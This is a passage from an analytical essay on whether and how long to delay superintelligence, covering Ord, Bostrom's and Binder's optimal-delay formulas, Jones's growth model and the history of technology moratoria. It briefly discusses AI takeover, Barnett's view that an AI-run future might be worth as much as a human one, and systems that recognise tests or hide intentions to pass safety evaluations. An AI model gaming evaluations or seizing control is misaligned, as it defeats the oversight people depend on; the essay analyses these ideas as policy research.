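The length of the future, τ, appears in neither formula. An advance is permanent, but it is worth no more in a future of a billion years than in one of a million unless the longer future also reaches a higher level of value. Reducing existential risk, by contrast, is worth more the longer humanity would otherwise last. Ord calculates that if humanity has a million years ahead and spends most of them at a high plateau of value, bringing all progress forward by a year is worth about as much as improving humanity's chance of survival by one in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve. His framework therefore supports Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed, and it also implies that speed may not be good at all.

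In the moving-end case for AI, superintelligence kills everyone whenever it arrives. Delaying it by ten years is then worthwhile even if researchers learn nothing in the meantime, because humanity gets ten more years. If humanity will instead survive until the Sun ends it, the same delay is a loss.

A restriction on AI doesn't fit the framework exactly, because Ord imagines all kinds of progress moving together, while a restriction holds back one technology as biotechnology, weapons, politics and safety research carry on. That could be better than a uniform delay if safety research catches up, or worse if the world spends longer exposed to engineered pandemics without AI's help against them. Ord says he is not arguing against progress, and he thinks it may well make sense to speed up some kinds, such as moral and institutional progress, relative to others.

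The framework also separates a delay from a permanent slowdown. Ord uses "speed-up" for a change that makes all later progress faster, as the industrial revolution seems to have done. The value of a speed-up does grow with the length of the future, but he doubts that most speed-ups depend on anyone's choice for long. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so starting it somewhat earlier probably only brought forward a change that would have happened anyway. By the same reasoning, a temporary restriction would only postpone whatever speed-up AI would bring. A permanent restriction would prevent it altogether, and a loss of that size should be counted under existential risk rather than as a loss from delay.

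### Replies to Ord

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a Substack essay, accepts Ord's distinction but argues that people should act as if the end date is fixed. A civilisation that destroys itself probably does so early, before spreading to other planets, and probably governs itself badly, so its future would not have been worth much. Most of the value lies in futures that last until some outside event ends them, and in those futures faster progress is good.

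The essay then counters that slowing down is the better bet if self-inflicted ends are 15 times as likely as fixed ones and futures without a self-inflicted end are only ten times as valuable. This overstates the case for slowing down, because it compares the total value of different futures, which Ord's formulas leave out. At the same odds of 15 to 1, an advance of one year always gives up a year at today's value and has a 1 in 16 chance of gaining a year at the final value. It is worthwhile on average if the final years are more than 16 times as valuable as the present ones, a threshold that a civilisation spread across a galaxy would easily exceed. Ord notes that if the final years are ten times as good as today's, a 10 per cent chance of a fixed end is enough to make an advance worthwhile.

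So the case for progress is stronger than it first appears, provided that moving faster doesn't change the chance of disaster. With AI, that is disputed, and the essay acknowledges that faster progress may well raise the risk. If it does, the effect on survival far outweighs the value of a few years gained.

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that speed could improve the odds. As the essay summarises them, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. The argument about time applies well to background risk but less well to launch risk, since launching sooner doesn't make the launch safer. The argument about wealth could apply to both, but only if governments spend the money on safety before the launch.

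Some supporters of progress object instead to the zero discount rate. A commenter on the forum post *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* raised this objection first. Ord had already answered that if progress shortens humanity's future, a defence based on discounting would amount to taking from later generations to benefit earlier ones. People who support progress because they think it helps everyone are unlikely to want that defence.

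### Whether a future run by AIs would be worth less

Bostrom's exchange rate assumes that an existential catastrophe destroys almost all future value. That is plainly true of an asteroid that kills all complex life, but Barnett argues that it is much less clear for AI. AIs that took control and killed or sidelined humanity might build a civilisation across the galaxies, and its members might have lives as good as any human's. He set out this view in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), where "unaligned" means having goals that differ from those people intended. In 2025 he developed it into a criticism of the usual case for delay.

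Barnett thinks an AI takeover that drove humanity extinct would be terrible for everyone alive at the time. But utilitarians are supposed to care about wellbeing regardless of who has it, and he says that people who appeal to astronomical stakes rarely give evidence that AIs would produce less of it than humans would. He suspects they are really motivated by a wish to preserve the human species, which may be reasonable but is not an impartial concern for wellbeing.

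If an AI-run future is worth a fraction a of a human-run one, one percentage point less risk of takeover is worth (1 − a) times as much delay as before. With a billion years ahead, that is 10 million years if an AI-run future is worthless, 1 million if it is 90 per cent as good, and ten years if it falls short by only one part in a million. Rough equality between the two futures is therefore not enough for Barnett's argument, because a tiny expected shortfall would still justify a ten-year delay. If there were instead a tiny expected surplus, the same delay would be a serious mistake.

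Barnett argues that nobody knows whether delay would make the distant future better or worse, so the decision should rest on the interests of people alive today. Delay does badly by that standard. In one of his examples, a ten-year pause that halves a 2 per cent risk of extinction would lose about eight times as many present lives as it would be expected to save.

The considerations are unlikely to balance exactly, though, and his critics give several reasons to expect an AI-run future to be worse. The best appears in a reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. The commenter expects the vast majority of value in the far future to come from somebody deliberately trying to create it, and only a little to arise as a by-product of economic activity. A civilisation that wants good lives to exist could devote whole galaxies to them, while one that wants something else will contain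 happy minds only where they are useful. The comparison therefore depends on whether humans and the successors they choose are more likely than AIs that escaped human control to want good lives for others. Humans have a mixed record, but some do want this, and future people will probably share much of their outlook.

Barnett can reply that AIs' values won't be arbitrary, because AIs learn from human writing and their makers train them to be kind. This is a fair point about AIs in general, but it is weaker for an AI that seizes power by force, because the seizure is some evidence that its training in kindness failed.

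Another reason for caution is that we don't know whether AIs would be conscious, as we know humans are. Most utilitarians would see no value in a civilization of machines that felt nothing. Barnett accepts that the case for alignment would be much stronger if alignment made future minds more likely to be conscious, but he wants proponents to show this rather than assume it. He also notes that on several leading theories of consciousness, a machine that performs the right computations would be conscious.

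Some critics say that not knowing what AIs value or whether they feel anything is a reason to wait, since people could study both questions before handing over control. Barnett objects that a pause isn't neutral, because its usual purpose is to ensure that AIs serve human interests, and if it succeeds, humans may keep control permanently even where AIs would have done better. The objection holds for a pause that ends in permanent human control, but it applies less to one used partly to investigate AI welfare.

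His criticism shows that the long-term case for delay depends on a judgement about AI minds for which there is still little evidence. It doesn't apply to people who openly value humanity's survival for its own sake, and it gives no one a reason to prefer a permanent ban. The reply about deliberate effort makes it more likely than not that an AI-run future would be worth less than a human-run one, but it doesn't establish how much less.

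The case for a control regime depends heavily on the size of the gap in value between a human-run future and an AI-run one. Suppose that a ten-year restriction cuts the risk of AI takeover by five percentage points but adds one percentage point of regime lock-in risk, and that lock-in would be as bad as extinction. If an AI-run future is worth nothing, the net benefit is equivalent to raising the chance of survival by four percentage points. If an AI-run future is worth 80 per cent as much as a human-run one, the reduction in takeover risk is equivalent to only one percentage point of survival, and the added lock-in risk cancels it out.

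## Calculating how long a delay is worth its cost

The options compared so far were launching superintelligence now, launching it after a fixed number of years, and never launching it. Someone who can choose the date needs to know when the benefit of another year of safety work no longer outweighs the loss from another year of waiting. The same kind of calculation answers this whether one prioritizes people alive today or the long-term future, but the answers can differ by decades because the two moral views count different losses during the wait.

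### The best date for people alive today

Bostrom supposes that launch risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r, so that a launch t years from now kills everyone with probability p₀e^(−rt). If the risk falls by a tenth every year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. A person alive now therefore has a chance of e^(−m₀t) of reaching the launch, and anyone who survives it can expect another 1/m₁ years. Adding the years before the launch to the years after it gives

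E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The best date is where this stops rising. Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling common factors leaves

p₀e^(−rt) × (m₀ + r) = m₀ − m₁

The left side contains the launch risk at time t, so the rule is to launch once that risk has dropped to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). It gets there after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If t* comes out negative, the risk is already low enough and the best date is today.

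With the death rates of the go/no-go model, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, delay is worthwhile until the risk reaches about 19 per cent. A system with a starting risk of 20 per cent reaches that level in about eight months, and one that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years.

Now suppose the starting risk is 50 per cent but safety work removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year. By the formula, it is best to launch at once, even for a system this dangerous, because a year's wait would raise the chance of success only from 50 to 50.5 per cent, a relative improvement of 1 per cent, while 2.5 per cent of the people who hoped to benefit would die. Each further year of waiting would bring a smaller relative improvement. If the starting risk were 80 per cent, the same rate of progress would raise the chance of success from 20 to 20.8 per cent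 in the first year, a relative improvement of 4 per cent, and the best delay would be 14 years.

Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the proportion of people who die that year. Very fast progress therefore also leads to short delays, because the work is soon done. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, Bostrom finds that the best delay is 3.9 years if the risk halves each year and 1.7 years if it falls by 90 per cent each year. He finds the longest delays when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. If the risk starts at 99 per cent and falls by a thousandth each year, the best delay is 58 years, and if there is no progress at all, it is best never to launch.

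These results depend heavily on the death rate, and 2.5 per cent a year, about three times the present rate, is too high for judging a short delay. It implies that 22 per cent of the people alive today would die within ten years, rather than about 7.5 per cent. If m₀ is 0.75 per cent, the best delay for a starting risk of 20 per cent rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure is a little shorter than 11 years, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. So a pause of several years can be reasonable where Bostrom's table gives a few months, even on the person-affecting view and even if success means a life of 1,400 years.

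### The best date for the long-term future

On the impersonal view, arriving a few decades late loses almost none of the value of the future. What matters is whether humanity survives both the wait and the launch. Damon Binder built a model on this basis in 2021, which Bostrom lists among the earlier work on the question. Let h be the background risk, here the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than the launch. The chance of surviving everything is

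S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

Write p for the launch risk at time t. The derivative is zero when rp = h(1 − p), so the best moment to launch is when p has fallen to h/(h + r). That happens after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(h + r)/h]

Neither Binder nor Bostrom applies this formula to the earlier example, but doing so gives a best delay of about 29 years, assuming a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. By then, launch risk is below 1 per cent. On the person-affecting view, the best delay for the same system was eight months.

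The difference between the two formulas explains almost none of this gap. If the yearly loss from waiting is 2.5 per cent in both, Binder's gives five months and Bostrom's eight. The rest comes from what counts as a loss. Using the actual death rate accounts for about ten years of the gap, as shown above. The remaining 18 or so come from the moral view, since a person-affecting planner counts every death during the wait, while Binder's planner counts only human extinction. A commenter on Bostrom's paper complained that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance. In this example, that choice accounts for about two-thirds of the gap.

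The long-run answer also depends heavily on background risk, which nobody knows with any precision. For the same system:

| Background risk per year | Best delay | Launch risk at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51 years | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% |

If the existing dangers were as high as 1 per cent a year, perhaps because people were using present-day AI to design weapons, someone who cared only about the long-term future would want about as long a delay as someone who cared only about people alive today.

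A delay well short of the optimum still gets most of the benefit. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent, launching immediately gives humanity an 80 per cent chance of survival. A ten-year delay raises that to 92 per cent, and extending it to the optimal 29 years adds only another four percentage points. If longer restrictions are also more likely to become permanent, this favours ending the delay early, although neither formula includes that lock-in risk.

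*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks together, and to increase it otherwise. Binder's condition shows that this is incomplete, because a high launch risk justifies delay only if people can use the time to lower it. A 50 per cent launch risk is far greater than any plausible background risk, but if waiting does not reduce it, delay only adds to the total risk.

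The formula also suggests why states might launch too early. A government that sees a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction in a war could treat that as its background risk and launch at a 9 per cent risk, when the best level for humanity is 0.9 per cent. Binder pointed out that publishing a new safety technique could therefore increase the danger if it made the system safe enough for such a government to launch but still too dangerous for everyone else.

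### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three refinements to the person-affecting model. Suppose people care less about later years of life, at a discount rate ρ. The best delay becomes

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Discounting always lengthens the delay in this version because ρ appears only in the numerator. Discounting shrinks the value of centuries of extra life but preserves most of the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy.

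If life after a launch would also be better, greater impatience can shorten the best delay rather than lengthen it, because people want the better life sooner. For example, if life is twice as good after launch, the starting risk is 50 per cent and yearly progress is 10 per cent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7. But at a 3 per cent discount rate, even an infinitely good life afterwards would not justify launching immediately at a risk above about 34 per cent, because another year of safety work would still improve the odds enough to outweigh the loss from waiting.

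The final refinement is risk aversion. Bostrom sets it at the same strength as before, so each additional year of life is worth somewhat less than the last. The table adds the refinements one at a time and ends with Binder's model for comparison. The last row does not appear in Bostrom's or Binder's work.

| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
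|---|---|---|---|
| Basic person-affecting model | 8 months | 9.4 years | launch at once |
| Plus 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | launch at once | 6.7 years | launch at once |
| Plus risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |
| Long-run model, 0.1% background risk | 29 years | 38 years | 170 years |

The middle column changes little across the person-affecting versions, but the right-hand column goes from launching at once to waiting 29 years and back to launching at once. When safety progress is slow, the gain and loss from a year of waiting are nearly equal, so small changes in values change the decision. The model's precise answers are therefore unreliable for anyone who believes both that launch risk is high and that safety research is slow.

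The recommended launch date gets more attention than the risk that remains on that date. With all three refinements, and if risk falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's planner launches at a risk of about 18 to 22 per cent, whether the starting risk was 20 per cent or 99 per cent. If risk halves every year, the planner launches at about 4 per cent. An optimal delay can therefore still end in a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, and a government could not defend that risk to its citizens by saying that the delay was the right length.

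### Pausing when the real system exists

Bostrom points out that a steady rate of safety progress is unrealistic. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the finished system, they can test it in confinement, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as the easier problems run out.

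He therefore splits the time to launch into a period before AGI becomes available and a deliberate pause afterwards. The first period lasts 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, with risk falling by 5 or 10 per cent a year. During the pause, risk falls at these yearly rates:

- 70 per cent for the first three and a half months
- 25 per cent for the next year
- 5 or 10 per cent for the following five years
- 2 per cent from then on

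On these assumptions, the first 16 months of the pause cut the remaining risk by nearly half. At 5 per cent a year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years.

The best pauses are therefore short. If AGI is ten years away and risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then, the best pause is between three and four months for a system whose launch risk today would be 20 per cent, and about 16 months for one whose risk would be anywhere from 50 to 99 per cent. If AGI were available today, the best pause would be 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80 per cent or more.

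These lengths largely reflect Bostrom's assumptions. He reports results for 56 combinations of scenario and starting risk, and a pause is worthwhile in 44 of them. In 32 of those, the pause ends exactly when one of his assumed phases does. In effect, the recommendation is to wait until progress slows down, at a time he chose. If the burst of progress lasted three years instead of 16 months, many of the recommended pauses would probably last about three years too. The qualitative point is stronger than the numbers, because researchers very likely do learn more in a given time with the real system than without it, but nobody has yet measured how much more.

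When Bostrom lets the planner speed up the first period as well, doing so is often best. In the example with AGI ten years away, a planner facing a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent should get AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 16 months. People who would have died during the ten years live to see the launch, and the pause makes up for much of the research lost by skipping those years. This result is the basis for the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", where the harbour is the ability to build AGI and the berth is its full deployment.

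Rushing to AGI saves time but doesn't make the launch safer. If launch risk starts at 20 per cent, ten years of ordinary progress and a pause of three to four months would lower it to about 8 per cent, while rushing and then pausing for 16 months would lower it to about 10 per cent. If the developers rush and then cannot pause, because a competitor is close behind or investors insist on launching, they launch at 20 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if they had taken the ten years and skipped the pause. A government that follows the first half of the slogan should therefore secure the pause first, for example through an agreement between the leading developers.

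The long-run view supports the first half much less. In this example, each year before AGI lowers the eventual launch risk by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, even after allowing for the later burst of progress. A background risk of 0.1 per cent offsets only a small part of that reduction, so someone concerned mainly with future generations would use those years and then pause as well.

Bostrom also considers what happens if systems just short of AGI make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons or raising the stakes between rival states. A rise in deaths shortens the best pause. If AGI is five years away, progress until then is 5 per cent a year, and the starting risk is 95 per cent, then doubling the death rate from the moment AGI arrives cuts the best pause from five years to 16 months.

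### Letting test results set the date

A planner who doesn't know how dangerous a system is should not commit to a launch date. In his last model, Bostrom initially treats seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual current risk. After every result, the planner updates the estimate of the risk and decides whether to launch or continue the work.

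These tests are weak but still useful. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five, so one or two passes can rule out the worst systems but cannot distinguish a 20 per cent risk from a 10 per cent risk. With AGI five years away and 10 per cent yearly progress until then, the expected pause ranges from under five months for the safest kind of system to five and a half years for the most dangerous. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent.

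Testing can also bring a launch forward. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately, Bostrom finds that testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because safe systems that test well can launch sooner. Average launch risk rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. Across all eight scenarios, testing raises the planner's expected utility by between 0.06 and 3.6 per cent. He says these gains are small partly because he made the tests infrequent and insensitive, and adds that researchers could also use the results of real tests to decide what to work on next.

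Under the model's assumptions, a dangerous system cannot recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If some systems could, passing would be weaker evidence of safety, and the most capable systems might have the least trustworthy results. Bostrom raises a different condition, that the people in charge must be willing to change their decision based on the results. This favours restrictions that make permission depend on evidence over those that set a date, provided they also specify what happens if the evidence stays ambiguous.

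### How much growth is worth a risk of extinction

Bostrom's and Binder's models measure success in survival and years of life. Economists have also asked how much danger people should accept in return for becoming richer. Barnett's argument against long pauses drew on one such paper, by Chad Jones of Stanford. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the following year, imagines that society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability δ of extinction. Running it for T years gives an expected welfare proportional to

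e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u is the value people get from a level of consumption and c₀ is consumption now. Setting the derivative to zero shows that society should stop the AI when

u(c)/(u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $40,000 a year and value a year of life at about $250,000, so a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they value extra goods less relative to staying alive.

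Jones assumes that AI would bring growth of 10 per cent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and tries extinction risks of 1 and 2 per cent a year. He calls the risk figures made up. Society should run the AI until a year of life is worth a threshold number of years of consumption, which equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. At a 1 per cent risk, the threshold is ten. How long it takes to reach depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that the AI should run for 40 years, which would increase consumption 55-fold and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the AI should run for only four and a half years, for 57 per cent more consumption and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. At a 2 per cent risk, society should never switch the AI on, because the threshold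 is five and a year of life is already worth six.

In his second model, the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start, and he calculates how large that risk can be before society should refuse to use the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

| Value of γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
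|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can make a life only so good. At 2 or 3, present living standards already bring people so close to that limit that even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Most of the willingness to take large risks comes from longer life, since lower mortality and extinction risk are, as Jones puts it, in the same units. This agrees with Bostrom's results. Someone who doubts that AI would extend life much should therefore be far more cautious, however fast they expect the economy to grow.

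Giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk of extinction if AI also reduces mortality. With γ at 2 and an AI that brings infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if the AI doesn't reduce mortality, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if the AI halves the death rate. According to Jones, the acceptable risk rises because longer lives are worth more when later years count for more. His model holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster, but he argues that the result doesn't depend on this. In a simpler case with the same number of births every year, AI doubles everyone's lifespan and thereby the population, and a utilitarian would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent.

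That result holds only if the choice is between using the AI now and never using it. If people can wait ten years and then use a safer version, nearly all future generations still get the longer lives, and the case for accepting a 91 per cent risk disappears. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that calculations like his apply from then on. They therefore can't show that it is a mistake to wait while the risk is still falling.

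### Adding a pause to the growth model

Jones's first model has no growth once the AI stops. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post named after the paper, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year when the AI is off and spreads the risk over time. A fast and dangerous technology has less to offer when the alternative is ordinary progress rather than stagnation. In the case that led to 40 years of use, the best period of use falls to about 15 years. With γ at 2 or 3, society should not use the AI at all.

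Houlden then adds a pause for safety work. In one test, the AI brings 30 per cent yearly growth, and a six-month pause reduces its yearly extinction risk from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 per cent. In the best case, the pause gains a little over 3 per cent of the value of the future, while typical losses are around 0.4 per cent. The losses arise because, with discounting, delaying very fast growth by six months lowers welfare more than the reduction in risk raises it.

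The post also calculates the best length of pause when each year of pausing cuts the risk by a fixed proportion. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only where safety progress was fast and either γ or the discount rate was low, with best lengths such as five or 13 years. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had returned the best answer near its starting point instead of the best overall. The corrected results show that some pauses are worthwhile after all. People who cite the post as evidence that pauses are rarely worthwhile are relying on the uncorrected table.

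In both versions, risk falls as time passes, regardless of what people do during the pause, but Houlden warns that a pause without investment in safety research is unlikely to make AI safer. The same caution applies to r in Bostrom's and Binder's formulas. If a restriction also stopped safety researchers from working with advanced models, r could fall towards zero, and every year of delay would then be a loss on either moral view.

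### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

All of the models above treat background risk as fixed. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that it depends on how fast the economy grows. In his model, humanity may be living through a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Faster growth raises the danger at first, but improves the odds of long-run survival by getting society through this period sooner. But if a larger economy makes catastrophe much more likely and the returns to research fall quickly, humanity may be unable to avoid disaster however fast the economy grows.

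He and the economist Philip Trammell have since revised the argument. The latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), criticises earlier studies for treating stagnation as safe. If dangerous technology already exists, stagnation prolongs exposure to it indefinitely. Suppose that a stage of development carries a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction and lasts 100 years. The total risk is about 10 per cent. If society moves through the stage twice as fast, the total falls to about 5 per cent, even though the yearly risk is unchanged.

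Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other mechanism is that richer societies are more willing to pay for safety, which is also why the value-of-life figure rises in Jones's model. This willingness could make risk rise and then fall as the economy grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high.

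Launch risk differs because it comes from a single step. The 2025 paper also covers this risk, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. Permanent stagnation can avoid it altogether. Running a dangerous experiment sooner doesn't change its risk unless haste makes the experiment itself more dangerous. But if doing things twice as fast more than doubles the yearly danger, faster growth raises the risk, and the safest growth rate is finite but still positive.

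The last of these cases fits AI best, since rushing leaves less time for safety work on each new system. The paper therefore supports the claim that a general, permanent halt to technology would be dangerous, but gives much weaker grounds for opposing a temporary restriction on one technology. Binder's formula can account for both existing dangers, which raise h and shorten the best delay, and safety work that needs time, which lowers launch risk and lengthens the best delay.

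The wealth mechanism has drawn the most criticism. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which discusses the 2020 paper, quotes Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats policy on existential risk as a single decision by the whole world. Real states compete, and a rich country may take risks it dislikes for fear that a rival will take them first. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the model makes consumption the source of existential risk, when new technology is the more likely source of the worst dangers. Without the link between consumption and risk, the model gives little reason to expect greater wealth to reduce those dangers.

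Even if the wealth mechanism works, it doesn't clearly count against a restriction aimed only at the most advanced AI, because the rest of the economy would keep growing during the delay. At 2 per cent growth a year, people would be about 22 per cent richer after a decade. In Jones's model with γ at 2, that would raise the value of a year of life from 6 to about 7.5 years of consumption. People would face the launch decision somewhat later and be willing to spend more on making the AI safe.

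## Checking earlier restrictions: how long they lasted and what they cost

The models above assume that a delay ends on the date the planner picks, but real restrictions last until somebody with the power to lift them does so. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett sorts past moratoria on technology into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. The table gives his main examples, plus the moratorium on commercial whaling, which he doesn't discuss.

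| Restriction | Condition for ending it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments (voluntary, July 1974) | Scientists assess the hazards or find ways to contain them | Containment rules replaced it after the Asilomar conference in February 1975 |
| Genetic health tests sold by the company 23andMe (US, November 2013) | The company wins authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA authorised a first test in February 2015 and reports on disease risk in April 2017 |
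| US funding of gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous (October 2014) | The government adopts a policy for reviewing such work | Funding resumed in December 2017 under a review procedure |
| Nuclear tests (US, UK and Soviet Union, late 1958) | One year at first, renewable while treaty talks progressed | The Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961; a 1963 treaty with no end date banned all but underground tests |
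| Human cloning (many countries, from 1997) | Usually none | Bans on cloning people remain in force |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors (March 2011) | Three months pass | They never restarted, and the country's last reactors closed in April 2023 |
| Commercial whaling (vote in 1982) | A review by 1990 | Still in force |

Barnett puts the first three in the quick group, and nuclear tests, cloning and the editing of heritable human genes in the lasting group. He uses Germany separately to show how a government can extend a pause it meant to be short.

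In each of the quick cases, somebody could meet the condition by completing a specific task, such as writing a policy or submitting a test for approval. The first and third restrictions gave way to regulation, so biologists went back to work under new rules. The pause on gain-of-function research hardly counts as quick, because it lasted more than three years, although officials let about half of the 21 halted projects resume in the meantime. In May 2025 President Trump again suspended funding for the most dangerous work. Virologists had announced an earlier, voluntary pause on bird-flu experiments in January 2012, which was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year.

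The restrictions that lasted are less alike. The moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history in October 1961, and a treaty limiting tests followed two years later. The treaty may have lasted because it required fairly little. Its members carried out well over a thousand further tests underground, while France and China never signed and kept testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

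Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, months before the Fukushima accident in Japan. The three-month moratorium therefore returned Germany to a policy that already had wide support. A country without that history might have let the moratorium expire.

Bans on cloning people have lasted mainly because hardly anyone wants to lift them. When scientists wanted a change, lawmakers sometimes made it. Australia banned all human cloning in 2002 and required a review, and in 2006 it allowed researchers to make cloned embryos while still forbidding cloned babies. A ban that people still support after 25 years hasn't outlived its purpose, so how long a restriction lasts doesn't by itself show that it has locked anything in.

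### Hand-picked cases and larger samples

Barnett lists three moratoria that became lasting bans and three that did not. These six are not a random sample, because people remember bans that caused a fight or are still in force and forget those that lapsed without trouble. Even a random sample of six with the same split would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 88 per cent for the share of moratoria that become lasting bans. Sorting cases by how they ended also does not show which group a new moratorium will join. None of the six restricted a technology that could transform the whole economy.

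A better test would take decisions that could have gone either way and track what happened to all of them. Zachary Freitas-Groff (2023) did this in *Persistence in Policy*, using more than 800 policies that US states had put to close referendums since 1900. Whether a proposal gets 49 or 51 per cent of the vote is largely chance, so the policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed should be alike in everything except the result. He estimates that narrowly passing a policy makes it more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. He attributes this to people no longer paying attention once the vote is over.

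This is the strongest evidence that an AI restriction could outlast its support. It applies equally to a restriction that narrowly fails, since the absence of a rule also persists. The explanation also gives some reason to expect less persistence for AI, because people would find it hard to forget a ban that costs companies a lot of money and keeps new medicine from patients.

Large institutions can be fragile. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton put the life expectancy of a national constitution at about 19 years and found that constitutions last longer if they are easier to amend. A control regime that can adapt may likewise last longer than a rigid one, which is an advantage only while the regime is still needed.

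States do leave treaties, though less often than they replace constitutions. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted about 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) found that only about half of the international economic organisations it examined were working properly. About 10 per cent had died, and 38 per cent were "zombies" that kept their offices and staff but made little progress on their mandates. An enforcement body that outlived its purpose in this way would be a milder outcome than the permanent tyranny that critics of a pause envisage, and apparently a much more common one.

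Expiry dates end some laws but not others. The US ban on assault weapons lapsed on schedule in 2004, after ten years. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was supposed to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001. Sixteen surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. These examples are also hand-picked, but they show that an expiry date guarantees only that legislators will decide whether to keep a law.

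### How a short pause becomes a long one

Barnett thinks a temporary moratorium would continue by default if companies had to prove that a system is safe before releasing it. He doubts they could do so in decades, or perhaps even centuries, because an AI might hide its intentions under close examination. He compares this with nuclear power in the United States, where building reactors is legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators can keep tightening the rules.

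The objection is fair for any law that requires proof, but a law can set a lower standard. Drug regulators approve medicines on good evidence from trials, knowing that some will turn out to be harmful. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would halt dangerous AI work until it can proceed without catastrophic risks. Unless the parties agree on how much risk is acceptable, a state that wanted to prolong the halt could always say that some risk remained.

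The longer a pause lasts, the harder it is to end, because overhang increases the jump in capabilities that would follow. Governments can foresee this jump, and Barnett expects them to respond by extending the pause or easing it very slowly. The problem is difficult because a slow release might well be the safe course at that point.

Some groups will also gain from a ban that other people wanted for safety. Workers may support it because AI threatens their jobs, and others may prefer the world as it is. The rules for lifting a restriction affect how much power these groups have. The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to set new catch limits, so just over a quarter of the voting members can keep the moratorium in place regardless of the scientific findings.

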